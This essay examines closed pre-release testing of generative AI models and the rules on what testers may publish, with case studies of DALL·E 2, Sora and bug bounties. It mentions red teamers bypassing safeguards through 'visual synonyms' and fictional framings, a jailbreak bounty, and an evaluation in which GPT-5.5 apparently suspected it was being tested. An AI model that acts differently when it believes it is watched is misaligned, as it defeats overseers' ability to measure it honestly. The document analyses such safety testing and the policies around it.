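# Closed testing of generative AI models and the rules on what testers may publish

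## What a closed test is and who takes part

Companies that build generative AI models, which produce text, images, video or code on request, often let some outsiders use a new model before the public can. For example, an illustrator might try out an image generator, or a virologist might check whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon. In return for early access, testers accept limits on what they may show or tell others. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates OpenAI's use of outside testers to the launch of its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Research organisations, large companies and governments now take part as well, and the limits have become contentious. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI and its competitor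 Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish.

In a closed test, a developer lets selected people use a model under certain conditions while the public has no access. Anyone from outside the company who takes part is a tester, whatever the purpose.

Internal testing involves only the developer's employees. Ahmad and colleagues suggest it for the early stages, when employees can work out which areas outside testers should focus on, and for cases where intellectual property or legal constraints make outside testing impractical. An open beta also tests an unfinished product, but anyone may sign up, so the developer doesn't choose the testers and can hardly expect them to keep quiet about it.

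Staged release is harder to separate from a closed test because they overlap. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places release methods on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with staged release near the closed end. Her example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, while studying possible harms with outside partners. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) describes a variant in which the developer starts with a small selected group of users and expands the group instead of the model. This gives the developer time to notice faults, and a fault does less damage while few people can exploit it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) counts early access for auditors as one form of staged release. That fits some closed tests, but a staged release is a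 plan to widen access, and a developer may instead shelve the model after learning from the testers.

Closed tests work best on the developer's own servers, where the developer can cut off a tester's access. The developer loses that control once someone else has the model's files. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer it first as a hosted service and only later as a download, but according to Solaiman, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaked after 12 days.

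### The testers

Artists and other early users show a developer what a product is good for and where it frustrates people. OpenAI gave artists early access to DALL·E 2 and later to its video generator Sora. The artists got to use a new tool before most of their profession, and OpenAI got feedback from them. It also got publicity when it allowed them to show their work.

Red teamers try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problems they find. Much of the work consists of getting around safeguards, which are protections in or around the model, such as training it to refuse some requests, filtering its output, and monitoring its users. In 2023 OpenAI advertised for members of a standing Red Teaming Network, seeking specialists in fields from chemistry and law to child safety and linguistics. Applicants needed expertise in a relevant field and could not have conflicts of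 interest, but they did not need experience with AI. OpenAI also gave weight to the languages they spoke and where in the world they came from. It offered pay for each project and said that as little as five hours a year would be useful.

Red teamers can influence a product. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers working on DALL·E found a class of "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, caught it imitating the user's voice in its answers.

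Red teamers in OpenAI's network worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal information it defines as confidential. OpenAI warned applicants that projects might stay confidential indefinitely. The company has published many of the findings, mainly in system cards, which are a developer's own reports on a model's capabilities, risks and tests, usually published at release. The public therefore often learns what red teamers found, but OpenAI chooses which findings to include and how to describe them.

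OpenAI also uses outside assessors for its most capable models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) divides their work into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that measures a model's capabilities or risks by its own methods. The evaluations OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 included tests of the model's ability to work alone for long stretches, its tendency to deceive, and its skill at attacking computer systems. METR, a non-profit, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. SecureBio has a test of practical virology. The evaluators worked on early snapshots, which are versions of a model saved during development and may differ from the one released to the public. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested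 versions both with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate steps.

That last kind of access can change how a result is interpreted. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the evaluator Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to block it or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, which looks reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (roughly, whether its aims match its developer's). Testers who saw only the answers would have missed this reason for caution.

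In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI used this form for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it planned to publish. It worried that a malicious user would retrain the models for harm, so it did such retraining itself to see how harmful they could become. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat that. The reviewers received records of the tests and details of the method over several weeks, and made recommendations. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and gave its reasons when it rejected a suggestion. Such a reviewer may never use the model, so the review is a closed test only in a loose sense, but it raises the same confidentiality problem.

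Some closed tests use subject-matter experts to probe a model. OpenAI asked a panel of biologists and similar specialists to try scenarios they devised themselves on a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, and the distinction is sound because the panel assessed what the model could do for a determined person, whereas a red teamer tests whether the safeguards would stop that person. OpenAI included the scores in its risk assessments for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer.

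OpenAI offers to pay all these assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline on principle. Payment does not depend on the result, so assessors do not earn more for a favorable one. But an evaluator that wants to see the next model early needs another invitation, which still gives it a reason to flatter the developer.

Vetted corporate partners use the model for their own work, and the testing is partly a by-product. On 30 September 2026 Google withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave it to a selected group, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The first users were cybersecurity specialists in Google's Fairwind Program. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google will use their feedback to strengthen the safeguards before it widens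 access, and has not set a date for general availability. The specialists get a head start in finding and repairing software weaknesses, which is very useful if attackers will later have the same tool.

The developer does not always choose the testers alone. In June 2026, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to a "small group of trusted partners", as the company is quoted in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* (Moon, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had requested the restriction. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) describes such cases, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as part of a general change in which the most capable models go first to those the company trusts and later, perhaps, to everyone else.

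Government institutes look mainly for dangers to national security. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this work. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give it models before release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments. The arrangement is voluntary. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Classified testing is part of the attraction for companies, which cannot easily judge a weapons risk when the relevant knowledge is secret.

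A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws, an old practice in software security. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak, here a single prompt that would make the model answer all five forbidden biology questions. Entry required vetting, and an NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Bounties are a borderline case of closed testing because they can continue after the model's public release. They belong in this discussion because the participants are still a selected group under secrecy rules.

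### From selection to release

A typical programme first identifies the risks to test for, then chooses testers to suit them. OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power when testing GPT-4, and to misleading or biased images when testing the image generator DALL·E 3. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with a hypothesis about what the risk is, who would cause it and who would be harmed.

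The agreement comes next. Testers sign before they see anything confidential, so they accept the limits on publication without knowing what they will find.

The developer then decides which version of the model to give testers. An early snapshot without safeguards reveals raw capabilities while there is still time to act on them, but it is often awkward to use and may understate what the finished model can do. Results also become outdated when the developer changes the model. A late version with all its safeguards is closer to the product but leaves less time to fix problems. The type of access also matters, because a tester with a programming interface can run thousands of prompts automatically, while someone using the ordinary chat window sees the model as a customer would.

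*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access depends on the developer's discretion and has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) attributes developers' hesitation to the risk of a leak, which it considers unlikely, and the demands on their own staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises its members to hand over only the minimum information that an assessment needs. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

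Testers report their findings, usually in a fixed format. A red teamer at OpenAI might submit the prompt, the model's reply, a category, a risk rating and a note explaining the rating. The company then checks each example against its policies. If no policy covers an example, the company has to write a new one or change what it wants the model to do.

Some testers' reports remain useful after the testing campaign ends. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when red teamers found gaps in DALL·E 3, OpenAI used their prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 generate many more of the same kind. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or rewrote the offending requests. OpenAI could run this test again on later versions.

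The developer decides whether to release, delay or repair the model. Testers supply evidence for that decision and may disagree with it. If the developer releases the model, it normally publishes a system card at the same time. The card summarises the outside testing, and a longer report from the evaluator sometimes accompanies it. OpenAI reviews and approves such reports before publication, for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

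### What a tester could publish, and how developers limit it

A tester leaves a closed test with four kinds of material that other people might want to see. Outputs are the pictures, text and code that the model produced. Findings are the tester's conclusions, such as a score, a failure or a judgement that a risk is serious. Methods are how the tester reached those conclusions, including the prompts and any trick that defeated a safeguard. The fourth kind is facts about the test itself: that it took place, which snapshot the tester had, for how long, with which safeguards, and who paid.

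These are easy to confuse, and different reasons apply to each. A finding depends on someone interpreting the model's outputs. For instance, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to an OpenAI document. Facts about the test can matter just as much. The same document cites a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute allowed ten times as much computation in a simulated cyberattack, and performance improved by up to 59%. Readers need to know how much computation was allowed to make sense of a score from such a test.

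Developers limit publication in a handful of ways, and often combine them:

- A ban on a category rules out one sort of material, such as realistic faces, and leaves the rest free.
- Approval of each item means that nothing appears until the developer has consented to it.
- An embargo forbids publication until a date or an event, typically the model's release.
- Redaction removes specified confidential details from a report that otherwise appears in full.
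- Total silence covers everything, as in OpenAI's biology bounty.

Coordinated disclosure, a custom from computer security, works somewhat like an embargo. Whoever finds a flaw reports it first to those who can fix it, and publishes after the fix or after an agreed deadline. Without a deadline, a developer could postpone publication indefinitely by never repairing the flaw.

How much a limit withholds from the public depends on whether it covers the model's outputs, the tester's conclusions, her techniques or the details of the test. A hypothetical photographer, Ines, spends two weeks with an unreleased image model and makes several hundred pictures. She concludes that the model will depict real politicians about one time in five, although a filter should prevent this, and she finds a wording that gets past the filter. Her agreement lets her post any picture without a recognisable person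 in it, so she can post her landscapes the same evening, but not the pictures of politicians that are her evidence. She may publish conclusions once the developer approves them, and it approves the one-in-five figure. She may not publish the wording until the filter works. The agreement also forbids her to describe the test, so she cannot say that she used an early snapshot, and readers cannot tell whether her figure applies to the released model.

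## Rules on sharing outputs: DALL·E 2 and Sora

OpenAI has set very different rules on what early users of its image and video models may share. In 2022, DALL·E 2 testers could share most of what they made, except realistic images with faces in them. Two years later, artists testing Sora complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. Both rules can keep harmful images off the internet, but requiring approval gives the developer more say over everything else testers make, including images that embarrass it.

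### The DALL·E 2 preview

In February 2022, OpenAI had 23 outside researchers look for flaws in DALL·E 2. One of their main suggestions was to give only trusted users access at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), and OpenAI followed this advice when it opened the preview in April. Vox put the first group at about 400 people, including OpenAI employees and board members as well as academics and creative professionals the company had picked. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) later gave a figure of 200 artists, researchers and trusted users. The two figures are compatible if the lower one excludes OpenAI's employees and board members.

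*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced on 18 May that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. By June the testers numbered in the low thousands, according to Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. Each tester could make 50 requests a day, and each request returned six images, reduced from ten that week, so one person could produce 300 images a day.

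Testers agreed to a content policy that banned hate, harassment, violence, sex, nudity and images meant to deceive. OpenAI also asked them to avoid politics and politicians. A block list included words such as "shooting". Testers could not upload photographs of people without their permission or use the images they generated commercially.

Jang wrote that OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, and to flag problematic images to the company. Testers seem to have treated the request as binding. At least one found it in a document that came with the acceptance email, but the terms on OpenAI's public website apparently did not mention it.

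Jang's wording covers only the sharing of faces, though some press reports described it as a ban on making them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022), for instance, reported that OpenAI had blocked the feature for security reasons. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, an account by a tester who wrote as Swimmer963, describes photorealistic faces appearing in images where the tester had not asked for any. Under the terms, those images had to stay private. The mistake in the press reports is understandable, because OpenAI did interfere with some faces. Platformer noticed a slight blur on most of them. When Swimmer963 asked for stills from the television series *Firefly*, all ten pictures showed the same man, who looked almost like its lead actor.

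Because the ban applied only to sharing, testers could still study faces and report what they saw to OpenAI. They could also criticise the model in public. Swimmer963 published a long list of its weaknesses with examples. DALL·E 2 could not spell, it mixed up the traits of two characters in one scene, and half an hour of effort did not produce an image of two dogs in Roman armour on a pirate ship looking at New York.

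### A violation rate of under 0.015%

Jang's update also gave the first figures on testers' behavior. Testers had made over 3 million images. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, less than 0.05% were flagged as possible violations of the content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, which works out to fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 images downloaded or shared. OpenAI deactivated accounts over the confirmed violations.

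Jang's percentage covers only the images that testers downloaded or shared, and she did not say how many of those there were. The Decoder applied it to all three million images the testers had made and got about 450, so that is roughly the highest the number could have been.

A bigger difficulty is that the rate counts only violations that a person or an automated system flagged. As a hypothetical example, suppose testers shared a million images, of which 5,000 broke the policy. If the system flagged 500 images and reviewers confirmed 150 violations, OpenAI would correctly report a confirmed rate of 0.015%, but the true rate would be 0.5%, more than thirty times as high. To estimate how many violations were missed, in this case 4,850, OpenAI would have had to review a random sample of the unflagged images as well. The 30% figure shows that most flags were false alarms, but a system that raises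 many false alarms can still miss many violations.

The rate also leaves out harm that broke no rule. If a tester asked for a chief executive and got a white man every time, neither the request nor the picture would violate the policy, so the rate would not include it. OpenAI chose the testers or admitted them from a waiting list, and they could lose a tool they had been eager to get, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the general public would behave.

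Jang wrote that OpenAI believed the face rule had been effective in limiting potential harm. It may have been, but we cannot tell from the low rate how much the rule contributed. OpenAI had no comparable group of testers who were free to share faces, and the content policy, the block list and the choice of testers could also have limited harm during the same period.

### Bias and the end of the face rule

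Jang gave bias as the reason for the face rule. DALL·E had inherited prejudices from its training data, and OpenAI was still working to understand and address them.

Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported in April 2022 that DALL·E 2 produced only white-looking men in business suits for the word "CEO", and women for "nurse" and "personal assistant". Vox printed results for lawyers and flight attendants from OpenAI's own account of the model's risks. Vice quoted the same documentation, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the model's outputs "sometimes reinforce societal stereotypes". OpenAI had also found that removing sexual content from the training data, partly to protect women, made the model draw fewer women overall.

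OpenAI therefore did not conceal that the model was biased, but outsiders had no way to check how biased it was. A few striking pictures cannot show this, because anyone can pick the worst or best results. A proper measurement requires giving the model a fixed list of neutral prompts, collecting many images for each and counting who appears in them. *DALL-Eval* (2022) proposed tests of this sort for gender and skin tone, but the original DALL·E's trained weights were not available, so it tested four models with public code and weights, including Stable Diffusion. It reported that recent models pick up specific gender and skin-tone biases from images and captions on the web.

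A tester in the DALL·E 2 preview could have made such a count and published the number without breaking the face rule. But she could not have published the photorealistic portraits behind it, so readers would have had to trust her classification of them, and disputes about bias are often about such classifications. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox that the field had not yet agreed on how to measure these problems, which made the pictures even more useful as evidence.

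OpenAI lifted the rule on 21 June 2022. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* quoted the email to testers, in which OpenAI attributed the change to two new measures against deceptive content. The system now rejected attempts to depict any public figure, including celebrities, whereas earlier safeguards had covered only politicians. It also stopped users from uploading a face to generate similar ones. A month later, in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), OpenAI added that it had used further techniques to prevent photorealistic images of real people's faces.

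These filters took over much of the face rule's function and were more precise. The rule relied on testers to comply and covered all realistic faces, even those of people who did not exist. A working filter refuses a request for a fake photograph of a celebrity, so there is no image to share, but an illustrator can freely share a face invented for a book cover.

They do nothing about bias, though, which was the reason OpenAI had given only a month earlier. In July, OpenAI announced a technique to make results more diverse when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. For some weeks before that, testers could share realistic faces from a model whose stereotypes OpenAI had not yet corrected. Fear of fake photographs had probably been part of the reason from the start. Swimmer963 had guessed that the limits on faces were meant to prevent fakes of celebrities.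 It is also possible, though less likely, that OpenAI decided bias was a poor reason to keep testers quiet.

OpenAI said that the sensitive and biased images testers flagged helped it design and evaluate the technique, so images the public never saw could still lead to a fix. It is hard to tell how well the fix worked because OpenAI gave no starting figure. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, which could mean a rise from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%.

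OpenAI launched the beta on 20 July and began inviting a million people from the waiting list. Users could now sell their images, including those they had made during the preview.

### The artists who tested Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024. It gave access to red teamers, and also to some visual artists, designers and filmmakers for feedback on making the model more useful to creative professionals.

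OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), published with the product that December, describes the results of this testing. Over nine months, more than 300 users from over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests, an average of roughly 1,700 each. Artists explained that a visible watermark interfered with their work, and OpenAI decided to let paying customers download videos without one, though the files still carry hidden data about their origin. OpenAI also concluded that a storytelling tool had to be more flexible than ChatGPT about some sensitive subjects. The artists said they valued being able to animate a photograph of a real person, but OpenAI planned to offer that feature to only some users at first because of the potential for abuse.

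Red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024. They found, for example, that a medical or science-fiction setting made it easier to get sexual videos, until OpenAI added further protections. A red teamer would keep rewording a prompt to find such a gap, which an artist might run into by accident.

OpenAI learned from both the artists' feedback and their prompts. It used prompts from the artists' trial to test Sora's filters, and the experience of early users helped it compile its lists of blocked words.

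### The letter and the three-hour leak

On 26 November 2024 a group of the artists put up a page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, that let anyone make videos with Sora. In an open letter published with it, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red teamers and creative partners, and that they now believed it was luring them into "art washing", or lending their names to the claim that Sora was good for artists. About 300 people had received access. The artists complained that hundreds of them were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, while a few would win a competition to have their films screened.

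The letter's complaint about publication takes up only a couple of sentences. OpenAI's team had to approve every output before an artist could share it, and Elwes and colleagues took this to mean that the programme was less about expression and critique than about advertising. They were not opposed to AI in art, and they recommended open-source video tools in the letter. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reported a claim that OpenAI was forcing testers to share only positive feedback. That claim is not in the letter, which also cites no particular video that OpenAI refused to approve.

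The artists had leaked access to the model, not the model itself. The developer Tibor Blaho examined the code of their page and found that it sent requests to OpenAI's servers with a fixed set of login details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). OpenAI could therefore end the leak by closing the connection, which it did after about three hours. It suspended access for all the artists in the programme, including those not involved in the protest.

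An OpenAI spokesperson replied that hundreds of artists had helped to shape Sora and had influenced which features and safeguards came first. *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the company stressed that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or even use the tool. The company said it had given the artists free access and would continue to support them with grants and events. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the artists' only duties were to use Sora responsibly and not to share confidential details during its development.

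That is a fair answer to part of the complaint about pay. The artists had agreed to take part, received something of value, and could stop whenever they liked. But the system card shows that their ordinary use of the tool was valuable to OpenAI even if they never wrote any feedback, so the letter's description of the work as "unpaid R&D" is not unreasonable.

OpenAI's reported reply is much weaker on the approval of outputs. An artist who dislikes the condition can leave, but leaving does not entitle her to publish the videos she has already made. It is also unclear how approval fits with OpenAI's short list of duties. Either an unpublished video counts as a confidential detail, which makes the duty of confidentiality a broad approval rule, or the artists had a third duty that the company left out. The artists' programme agreement would settle this, but neither side's public statement quotes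 it.

The leak also created a risk that the letter does not mention. Red teamers were still testing Sora's safeguards in late November, and for three hours the system was open to people who had not been selected by OpenAI and had accepted none of its conditions. Goldman reports that they quickly began posting their experiments. One clip mentioned by TheWrap, of a drug-fuelled techno club, was not seriously harmful, but the artists could not have known in advance what strangers would make. They could have protested against the approval rule by posting their own unapproved videos, which would also have broken their terms but would not have given anyone else access to Sora.

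Sora went on sale on 9 December, less than two weeks later. According to *Sora is here*, OpenAI limited uploads of people at launch while it refined its protections against fakes.

### Three outputs under the two rules

The effects of a category ban and of item-by-item approval depend a good deal on the picture, as three cases show: a fake news photograph, a racist stereotype and an ugly failed image.

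The DALL·E 2 face rule would have let a tester post a photorealistic picture of a flooded underground station in a city where nothing had flooded, as long as the picture contained no people. The content policy forbade images meant to deceive, but that depends on the tester's intention, which the picture itself may not show. If the picture included a frightened child on the platform, the face rule would have barred the tester from posting it. That rule no longer applied after June 2022, and the filters that replaced it would not have blocked the picture, because the child does not exist and resembles no celebrity. The Decoder raised this problem at the time, using the example of invented children in a war zone.

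Approval of each item can catch both versions of the flood, because a reviewer sees the picture and can ask what it is for. This is the best argument for the Sora rule, which protects people who might be deceived and still allows some realistic faces. But the reviewer has little control over a caption added after a video is approved. OpenAI similarly noted in the Sora system card that a protest scene can be legitimate art, but can also be disinformation if someone presents it as a current event. A tester who intends to deceive is also unlikely to submit the picture for approval.

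Stereotypes are the harder case because a picture can both do harm and be evidence of harm. Suppose a tester asks for "a criminal" twenty times and gets twenty photorealistic pictures of black men. Under the face rule, she can't publish any of them. This spares black people another insulting image, which was presumably OpenAI's aim when it cited bias. But it also shields OpenAI from criticism and denies the people insulted by the stereotype the evidence they would need to demand a correction. The tester can still write that all twenty pictures showed black men, and if the model does the same in watercolour, she can publish those pictures because they are not photorealistic.

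Under the approval rule, a tester who wants to publish evidence against OpenAI has to ask the company for permission. OpenAI might well agree, since it has itself published unflattering examples from DALL·E 2. But it could also refuse because the image is offensive, which would be a respectable reason, and an outsider could not tell such a refusal from one meant to protect the product. The artists' letter does not show that OpenAI ever abused this power, but such abuse would leave little visible evidence.

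The interests are simpler when an output is flawed but harmless, such as a Sora video in which a woman walks through a table or a DALL·E picture of a shop sign that reads "BAKREY". Neither deceives or insults anyone. The face rule allows testers to share the sign, and much of the early writing about DALL·E 2 discussed failures like it. The same rule would block the woman if she looked realistic and her face were visible, but only because the rule covers such a broad category. An approval requirement allows the developer to block both. The developer might argue that the fault will be fixed by release, so the clip would give a false impression of the product. That is a reason to label the clip with the version and date. Withholding it mainly protects the developer's reputation and leaves customers who are deciding whether to pay for the tool worse off.

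Testers can apply a category ban themselves before posting, without company review. This mattered for DALL·E 2, whose 2,000 testers could each make 300 images a day, or 600,000 in total. Reviewing even the small part they wanted to share would have taken a large staff. Sora's 300 artists made fewer than 2,000 requests a day on average, so reviewing what they wanted to publish was feasible. Requiring approval also delays publication, and a developer can extend the delay by not answering.

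A category ban is also easier to criticise than an approval rule. OpenAI's face rule was crude, and its stated reason changed within five weeks, but people outside the preview could see this because the rule and the reason were public. Under an approval rule, each decision is private. A developer could reduce this problem by listing the grounds on which it may refuse, answering within a few days and giving its reason in writing. The tester could then at least say that she had asked to publish a video and that the company had refused on a particular ground. The rule would then be close to a set of category bans with a person to judge the doubtful cases, which seems to me about right for a small test of a powerful video model.

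### Filters in more recent models

OpenAI has since built more of the control into the product itself. When it introduced Sora 2 in 2025, it again began with a limited number of invitations. The *Sora 2 System Card* says that OpenAI restricted these users' uploads of video and of images showing a photorealistic person, and set strict thresholds for content involving minors. These limits apply before a video is made, whereas the rules for the DALL·E 2 testers and the Sora artists applied to finished work.

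OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) describes a fuller version of the same approach. One set of classifiers, programs that sort material into permitted and forbidden, checks the written request before the system generates anything. Another set checks uploaded images, and a final check examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

Filters of this kind affect the three outputs differently from either sharing rule. They can stop a fake news photograph if the request or the picture reveals the deception, though a flooded station with no people in it may still look harmless. The misspelt bakery sign breaks no policy and reaches the user. The row of identical chief executives very probably does too, since each picture is harmless when a classifier assesses it alone and the bias appears only when someone compares twenty of them.

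## Does silence about a test prevent misuse?

Filters limit what a model produces. Developers also ask testers to keep quiet about what they saw, and the main safety reason is that publication could help someone misuse the model. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The item that the tester would publish would help someone do harm.
2. That person could not easily get the same help elsewhere.
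3. The testers' silence keeps the item from that person for long enough to matter.
4. The developer or others use the time gained to build safeguards, and this is worth more than what the public loses by not knowing.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. For example, hiding even a very dangerous picture from a forger does not prevent misuse if he already has an equally good one.

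How well the premises hold depends on the item. Suppose a tester's notes contain four items. The first is a photorealistic picture of a finance minister taking an envelope of cash. The second is a wording that makes a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. The third is a score showing that the model completed 7 of the 10 stages of a simulated break-in at a company. The fourth is a passage from a biology test in which the model correctly explains why an experiment with a dangerous virus keeps failing.

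### What would help a wrongdoer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough to create the risk, and sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous possibility that was already public, because this saves people who want to do harm from searching through countless options.

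The biology passage is a data hazard, because someone growing the virus might be stuck at that point. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. A teenager without a laboratory can't use the passage, and a state weapons programme probably doesn't need it. A trained biologist working alone with bad intentions might gain a lot from it.

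Anyone can copy and paste the wording that defeats the chatbot's safeguards, so it could help far more people. But they would need access to the chatbot, and hardly anyone has that during a closed test.

The picture of the minister can do harm, because anyone can post it and claim it is real, but it can only smear that one minister. A forger who wants a different picture needs the model itself, which the tester's picture does not give him. Most pictures that testers make, such as Ines's landscapes, are no use to a forger. Shevlane and Dafoe write about publishing research papers, code and trained models, which help people build or run a system of their own, so their worries apply much less to a single output.

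A test score gives hardly any help to someone who wants to misuse a model. Nobody learns to break into a company by reading that a model completed seven stages out of ten. Criminals might use the score to choose which model to try after release, but they will be able to learn that from the developer's advertising too. A more specific finding can be dangerous, though. If a tester reports that the safeguards fail mainly for requests in one language, readers know how to get past them.

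It is also hard to predict what wrongdoers will want. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it had prepared mainly for misuse such as misleading political content. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of aims, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's answers because it feared long misleading articles, but found that such caps had little effect on policy violations. A developer that decides before release what testers must keep quiet about can misjudge the likely misuse in the same way.

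### Substitutes and Stable Diffusion

People faked photographs long before image generators existed, and putting a false caption on an old photograph takes even less work. During the debate over GPT-2, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered a comparison with Photoshop by pointing out that fake media had never been so easy to generate. That is a good answer when someone wants a thousand fakes. But it supports limiting who can use the model more than limiting what testers can show, since a single picture of the minister saves a forger perhaps an afternoon's work.

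Testers' silence about one model can do little to prevent misuse once a competitor openly releases another. After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, anyone with a suitable computer could download a capable image generator and run it where no company could refuse a request or see the result. Two months earlier, OpenAI had lifted its rule against DALL·E 2 testers sharing realistic faces. If it had kept the rule until the autumn, testers would still have been withholding such images even though forgers could make them at home with Stable Diffusion.

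The usual reply is that a delay can still help, even if a substitute is on its way. Once the substitute exists, though, the delay has helped only if someone used it to build defences that work whatever tool the forger uses, such as methods for detecting fakes or checks by social media companies. About four months passed between the start of the DALL·E 2 preview and the release of Stable Diffusion. OpenAI used part of that time to build filters against pictures of public figures, but those filters applied only to its own product, so they did not stop forgers who used Stable Diffusion.

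Researchers sometimes say that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. This is a good reason for companies to agree on restraint beforehand. It is less convincing after a competitor has permanently released a model on the internet, because keeping quiet about a different model can't undo that release.

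The danger of wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguards also depends on what substitutes are available. Someone who wants a page of insults doesn't need to trick a well-guarded chatbot if they can download an open model that will write them. Getting past the safeguards is worthwhile only for tasks the closed model does better than open ones. The wording is therefore more dangerous if it works on a strong new model, and if it unlocks help with something difficult like virology.

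Whether a reader could find the information in the biology passage elsewhere depends on how much of it is in textbooks. Test writers have reason to avoid questions that a web search would answer, because these reveal little about the model's skill. The details in a good test are therefore likely to be harder to find than most. Even if each detail is public somewhere, a collection of the ones that matter would be an attention hazard, because it would show readers which details to focus on.

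### How much time silence gains

If the developer plans to release the model next week, a tester who does not publish her fake picture of the minister delays similar fakes by a week. After the release, anyone can try to make one, with only the product's filters to prevent it.

An embargo that ends at release is poorly suited to wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguard. Outsiders cannot use the wording while the model is closed, but they can from the day of release, when the embargo lets the tester publish it. If the developer has not repaired the safeguard by then, the silence needs to last until the repair is done. The wording might also work on the developer's older, public models, in which case secrecy matters immediately.

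Someone could use the biology passage without using the model, so the risk of publishing it doesn't depend on the model's release date. Testers would have to keep the passage secret for as long as the virus is dangerous, which may be decades.

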